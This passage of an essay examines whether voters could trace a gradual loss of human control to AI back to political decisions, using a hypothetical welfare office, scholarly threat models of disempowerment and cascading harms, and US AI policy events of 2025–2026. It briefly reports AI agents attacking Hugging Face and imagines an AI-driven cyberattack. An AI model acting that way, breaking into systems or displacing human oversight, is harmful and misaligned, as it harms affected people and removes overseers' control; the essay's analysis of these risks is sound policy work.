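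They start with the economy. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. (The shares overlap because one measures income and the other measures spending.) People earn money by working and spend it on things they want, so firms have a reason to produce those things. If AI systems did most of the work, less of the money would reach workers. Firms that insisted on human decision-makers would lose business to faster rivals. People would also have less reason to learn skills that machines were about to take over, which would make them even easier to replace.

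Harmful ideas have been limited because only living people could spread them, and communities that adopted ruinous ideas tended to fail. That limit weakens if AI systems write and recommend much of what people read and watch. Even then, people might make more art than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are flourishing on their own terms but have little influence over the countries around them.

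Governments depend on citizens' taxes, on soldiers and police who can refuse an order, and on officials who use their judgement. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. The same might become true of a government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies. Elections could continue, but if politicians relied on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant, voters could replace the politicians without changing very much.

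Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one healthy institution could protect the others. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, for instance, people would depend on the state just when it no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from replacing people would also spend some of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not estimate how likely the outcome is or when it would arrive. They assume that AI systems will become better or cheaper than people in nearly every role. If people keep an advantage in many jobs, institutions will go on needing them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, although they think people can still intervene.

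The milder version of the scenario is harder to trace because people grow richer while the share of economic decisions they make shrinks. Retrospective voters would conclude that things had gone well and re-elect the government.

### Harms that add up to a crash

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a gradual route that does end in a visible disaster. She says most writing about AI catastrophe imagines a single decisive event, such as an extremely capable system seizing resources. In her alternative, smaller harms build up and interact until society is so fragile that a shock it might once have survived brings it down. She compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems trivial.

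Her illustration is set in 2040. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone. Fake material has made it hard to know what to believe, criminals can break into household devices, and governments constantly watch their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who already distrust official information. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

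An abrupt event can hide a slow cause by giving people a more obvious one. If a blackout hit three continents, voters would probably blame the attackers or whoever was in office that week, and few would think of the officials who had allowed insecure devices into homes fifteen years earlier.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many small harms. She replies that this difficulty is a reason to set up better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. But her scenario is a thought experiment and shows only that such a collapse is conceivable. Any of its steps might not happen, or people might repair the damage from one harm before the next arrived.

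### A public that fights back

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts leave out most of politics. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe many ways in which one problem makes another worse, but Jedlička finds nothing in their scenarios that slows the process down, because the public in them mostly looks on.

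History gives him good reason to expect otherwise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.

People also act on what they believe is coming. If customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička argues that the belief that AI is about to escape human control could instead prevent that escape, by provoking a strong enough reaction. He calls such a reaction a "social singularity", and it could come before any technical breakthrough.

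He also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions, and AI is already spreading through them at different speeds. These differences could give people unaffected neighbours to compare themselves with, which they might otherwise lack in a gradual loss. If German officials still read every benefit claim and French officials did not, French claimants could compare their experience with that of German claimants.

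The critique also implies that much of the worry about traceability may be unnecessary. In a footnote on layoffs, Jedlička remarks that whether AI caused them matters less than whom the public holds responsible. A government that expects to be blamed for AI, fairly or not, has a reason to be careful with it.

But politicians would learn as little from this as from any general verdict, since a government that kept officials in charge of benefit claims would do no better with voters than one that didn't. Angry voters may also demand the wrong remedy. For example, they might get chatbots removed from schools while the welfare office carried on as before.

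Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the change and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", and propose laws requiring human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and social norms against handing over too much. They expect resistance to be difficult, but they don't claim there will be none. Jedlička admits that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at, but he does not say under what conditions resistance succeeds. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

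The two sides agree that people might eventually react, but disagree about how early and how effectively. That depends heavily on what people can notice and whether they can trace it to a decision and a politician.

### A baseline that moves every year

Suppose officials at a welfare office review every benefit claim. The office then begins letting software decide some claims alone, and the share reviewed by a person falls by 8 percentage points a year.

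| Year | Claims a person reviews | Change since the year before | Change since year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | – |
| 1 | 92% | −8 points | −8 points |
| 5 | 60% | −8 points | −40 points |
| 10 | 20% | −8 points | −80 points |

Someone who applies in year 0 is certain to have a person look at her claim. The chance of this falls to 60% in year 5 and 20% in year 10. Each applicant gets a letter that says yes or no, and unless the letter mentions the software, she can't tell whether a person looked at her claim.

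Most people would also have nothing to compare their claim with. A woman who needs help once in ten years sees the system only as it is that year. A man who leaves school in year 8, when the figure is 36%, may think that software has always decided most claims. Even the staff might see each year's change as minor, because more than nine-tenths of the work is usually the same as the year before.

There may be no single decision to blame. In the first year, the office might try the software on its simplest claims. The next year a hiring freeze leaves it short of staff, and the year after that a manager raises the limit on the value of claims the software may decide. Then the office renews its contract and gets a newer version that can handle disability claims. Each step could be sensible given the one before.

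Elections would spread the responsibility further. If one party governed in years 1 to 4, its rival in years 5 to 8, and the first party again after that, 48 of the 80 points of change would have happened under the first party and 32 under its rival. A voter who objected to the change could only choose between two parties that had both gone along with it.

The effect might show up in mistakes. Suppose the office receives 100,000 claims a year, officials wrongly refuse 2% of people, and software alone wrongly refuses 4%. Wrong refusals would rise by 160 a year, from 2,000 in year 0 to 3,600 in year 10. An auditor could find that increase, but the 160 additional people refused each year would be scattered among 100,000 claimants, and most would know nobody else in the same position.

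The software might instead make fewer mistakes than the officials did. Claimants would then be better off and have nothing to complain about, although people would have given up just as much control. This makes it hard to trace the loss of control through its victims, because a system can take decisions away from people without harming anyone the decisions are about.

Voters do sometimes respond to slow changes. Housing costs, for example, can rise for decades and still become an election issue. But everybody who buys or rents a home learns the price, and newspapers report the average. Voters would learn about the welfare office's 8 points a year only if somebody counted them and published the result.

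### Decisions with a date and decisions without one

Even someone who had noticed the loss of control would need to find a government action behind it, and such actions can take very different forms. Among US national decisions about AI in 2025 and 2026, some were permissive and one was a refusal to decide.

| Date | What happened | What a voter could point to | Politicians on record |
|---|---|---|---|
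| January 20, 2025 | Trump cancelled Joe Biden's order on AI safety | A signed order | The president |
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate removed a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill | A vote of 99 to 1 | All 100 senators |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | A signed order | The president |
| September 16, 2026 | The Senate did not take up a bill requiring a "kill switch" | One senator's objection | Two senators |
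| September 2026 | The House left for its election break without voting on its main AI bills | Nothing with a date | Nobody directly |
| September 29, 2026 | The Senate did not take up a bill on AI risk and security | One senator's objection | Two senators |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump and six executives signed a voluntary accord | A signed page | The president |

The presidential orders are the easiest to trace. Biden's order required the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government, and Trump ended it on his first day back in office. A citizen who knew about this could identify the decision, its date and the president who made it. She would still have to connect it with something that had happened to her, and it would be hard to link a missing test report to a refused benefit claim.

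The House's inaction is the hardest to trace. A bipartisan group drafted a package of AI bills in June 2026, and Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the parts sent to the Science Committee cleared it in July. By September 17, none had reached the House floor. The bill on catastrophic risk was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee. Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

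Legislatures often delay like this, and the delay may be reasonable. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Someone harmed during the delay could hold him partly responsible, since he has great influence over what the House votes on. But they could not name a day on which he decided anything, and only voters in his Louisiana district can vote against him.

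The accord of September 29 looks much more like a decision. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it at the White House, along with OpenAI's president. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it is one page long and sets out four layers of control. Under the accord, companies should monitor what their models can do, including whether they might hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should also assess it, and a board committee should oversee everything.

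No court can enforce these promises, but Trump called them "morally binding", and the document leaves open turning them into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord is only partly traceable. A voter can easily find the event, the date and the president's part in it, but to her it looks like government action on safety. The accord was permissive because it imposed no legal duty, and she will notice that omission only if she knows a law was possible. A supporter of the accord could fairly reply that some rules are better than none, that companies may keep promises they made in public, and that Congress was not about to pass anything stronger.

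The accord's controls also have little to do with the welfare office. They concern dangerous abilities and AI systems that misbehave, so an office could cut human review from 100% to 20% using a model that satisfied all of them. On the same occasion, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". Anyone who later searches government records for decisions from these years will need to know both the old and new terms.

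### Legislators without a record

Arnold's last condition is that a voter can see what her own representative contributed. The Senate's two objections in September 2026 show how little of that contribution can be visible.

The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent if no senator objects. On September 16, the Republican John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to build in a way to shut it down. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul said Congress should understand the technology before imposing such a broad rule. He asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as another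 delay.

Thirteen days later, on the day of the accord, the Democrat Mark Warner tried the same procedure with his own AI safety bill. Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), which relied on Warner's office for the account. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the midterm elections on November 3.

Voters in Kentucky and Texas can find out what Paul and Cruz did, but in each case the other 98 senators left no record of where they stood. Some of them may have been relieved that a colleague objected, but their constituents won't know. Party affiliation doesn't help voters much in the first case either, because one Republican stopped another.

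Voters also learn little about what a senator wants from the senator's objection to a bill. While Cruz was blocking Warner's bill, he was helping to negotiate another. That proposal would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable care, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard. Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules, because existing powers were enough. By September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) was reporting that senators might not even introduce a bill before the election. When talks fail in private, voters are left with several accounts of who was to blame.

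The proposed ban on state AI laws is a contrasting case. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote, with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have opposed the bill if she had. The bundling that Arnold described hid the clause even from her.

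In the Senate, members had to vote on the clause separately, and 99 voted to remove it. Even Cruz, who had championed the ban, joined the majority once he had clearly lost. Senators had several reasons for opposing the ban, including respect for states' rights and concern about child safety, so the vote doesn't prove that they feared voters. But hardly anyone wanted to be on record supporting it. In December 2025, Trump pursued part of the same aim by executive order, without asking Congress.

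Reporters followed these national decisions closely. The decisions behind the welfare office's figures, such as the hiring freeze and the contract renewal, would have received much less coverage and probably had no elected politician's name on them.

### How far the submerged state is a guide

Mettler's work helps explain part of this. An employer, insurer or software firm usually stands between a citizen and the government decision that let AI into her life, much as a bank stands between a student and the subsidy on her loan. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies building AI already have a reason to oppose some kinds of regulation, just as banks had a reason to defend subsidised loans.

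The comparison fails because the benefits Mettler studied were hidden, while the benefits of AI are likely to be visible. A claimant gets her money in two days instead of six weeks, and a minister can hold a press conference about it. But she is not told in any letter that fewer people in the office understand or can change how it decides claims. Mettler's homeowners gave government too little credit, while these claimants might give it quite a lot for a change they would like less if they knew its full effects.

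A mortgage deduction also belongs to a particular person, so a homeowner who learned about it could work out that it was worth $2,200 to her. Influence over institutions can't be divided up like that. Suppose 100,000 voters in a county could once together get their welfare office to change a bad rule, but after ten years of automation the office tells them that the software doesn't allow it. Each voter had only one part in 100,000 of the old influence, so she has lost almost nothing individually, and no lawyer could tell her what to claim.

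A loss that everyone suffers jointly also produces no victims like those of Robodebt, who could each dispute their own debt. Environmental groups face a similar problem when a species dies out slowly, and they solve it partly by counting the animals. Kulveit and colleagues say we often lack an outside reference point for measuring human influence. They suggest substitutes such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how complicated laws have become.

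Finally, Mettler could explain a hidden subsidy to her participants in a few sentences, and no one could reasonably dispute the explanation. An instigator who tells voters they are losing control of their institutions is making a claim that experts dispute. Opponents can say that software is only a tool, that officials still set the rules, and that claimants get better service. They may be right, so a fair-minded voter could hear both sides and not know whether there was anything to trace.

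### What could make the loss easier to trace

There is still a reasonable case that voters would find out. In Jedlička's terms, the summer and autumn of 2026 look like an early test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and members of Congress from both parties proposed bills in response. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of rival companies agreed with him. Shares in AI companies fell around the world.

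These were instigators in Arnold's sense, and unusually credible ones, since they came from inside the industry and were asking for something that could cost it money. Trump nevertheless called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and said he had never seen business leaders ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. But within a week of Coxon's warning, senators were negotiating over new duties for AI companies. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that two of them, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill. So some politicians want their position on AI on record, perhaps because they expect voters to like it.

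Fear of being traced could also restrain legislators to some degree before voters know anything, and the 99 votes against the ban on state laws fit the survey experiments on lawmakers. Journalists could help too by charting ten years of the welfare office's purchases, which would let readers see the fall from 100% to 20% as clearly as if it had happened in a day.

The weakness of this case is that the alarm of 2026 was about sudden failures. According to WLRN, the bills before Congress would require audits of the largest developers, ways to shut AI systems down, and methods for tracking autonomous AI agents. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar planned to ban "superintelligence" altogether. None of these measures, as WLRN describes them, would reveal how many benefit claims a person still reads. An incident draws attention to the kind of failure that caused it, so legislators who have dealt with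 rogue agents may feel that they have dealt with AI as a whole.

States might do more. For three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, Obernolte's package would override state laws on how companies build AI models, but it would leave states free to regulate how people and organisations use them. A state could still require its welfare office to publish the share of claims that a person reviews. That would be a modest law, and few people would probably campaign for it.

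The incidents could have an indirect effect, though. People who have heard that AI agents broke into a company may look more closely at the software in a benefits office, even though the two systems have little in common. If Jedlička is right that people respond to what they think AI is, one dramatic failure could make them more cautious about AI in general.

### Whether tracing would come while people could still act on it

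The government's admission in court came four years after cabinet approved Robodebt. In four years, the invented welfare office would go from reviewing every claim to reviewing 68% of them. The anti-corruption commission's findings on individual officials came eleven years after cabinet's decision, when the welfare office would be reviewing less than 20% of claims.

Tracing a loss of control to a decision, even late, is still useful if people can undo the decision, and they often can. The Australian government stopped Robodebt, and an agency can cancel a software contract. But many such decisions together may be hard to undo once the people who used to do the work have gone.

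Suppose each official in the welfare office can review 1,000 claims a year, so reviewing all 100,000 takes 100 officials. As the software takes over, the office lets officials go, until 20 are left in year 10. Suppose too that it can train 10 new officials a year on top of replacing those who leave. If voters demanded in year 5 that officials review every claim, the office would have to train 40 more, which would take four years. If voters demanded this in year 10, it would have to train 80, which would take eight.

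A government elected in year 10 on a promise to restore human review would therefore face the next election, four years later, with the figure at 60%. Voters who had traced the problem correctly and voted accordingly might conclude that the new government had broken its promise. The government would also have had to pay for 40 extra officials while other offices were still cutting theirs.

Kulveit and colleagues expect something worse than delay, because they think AI could weaken the elections, courts, protests and objecting officials through which voters correct a government's mistakes. If most of the state's revenue no longer came from people's work, losing their goodwill would harm it less. Voters might then know exactly which decisions had led to this but have no effective way to act on that knowledge. Nobody has observed AI causing this in a democracy, and the oil states that Kulveit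 and colleagues use as a comparison differ from rich democracies in many other ways.

Jedlička's own account gives some support to the concern about timing. He says that early choices become hard to reverse once people have built routines, investments and rules around them, and that some risks become clear only much later, or after a technology is deeply entrenched, as with fossil fuels and climate change. Societies have usually corrected themselves in the end, but he warns against taking too much comfort from this, because the societies that failed to do so did not survive to be counted. On this point he is closer to the people he criticises than his paper's tone suggests.

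Since voters are likely to react late, it may help to have a measurement that doesn't depend on them. Kasirzadeh's sector-by-sector monitors would need a threshold, and the choice of threshold makes a large difference. Under a law that obliges the welfare office to consult the public whenever human review falls by more than 10 points in a year, a steady fall of 8 points a year would never require a consultation. A law that sets a floor of 50% would take effect in year 7, when the figure drops from 52% to 44%. The office would then have to train six officials to get back above the floor, which would take less than a year.

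A floor of 50% is arbitrary, and a government might have good reasons to go below it if the software turned out to be fairer than the officials. A minister could then ask the legislature to lower the floor, but that would take a bill and a vote.
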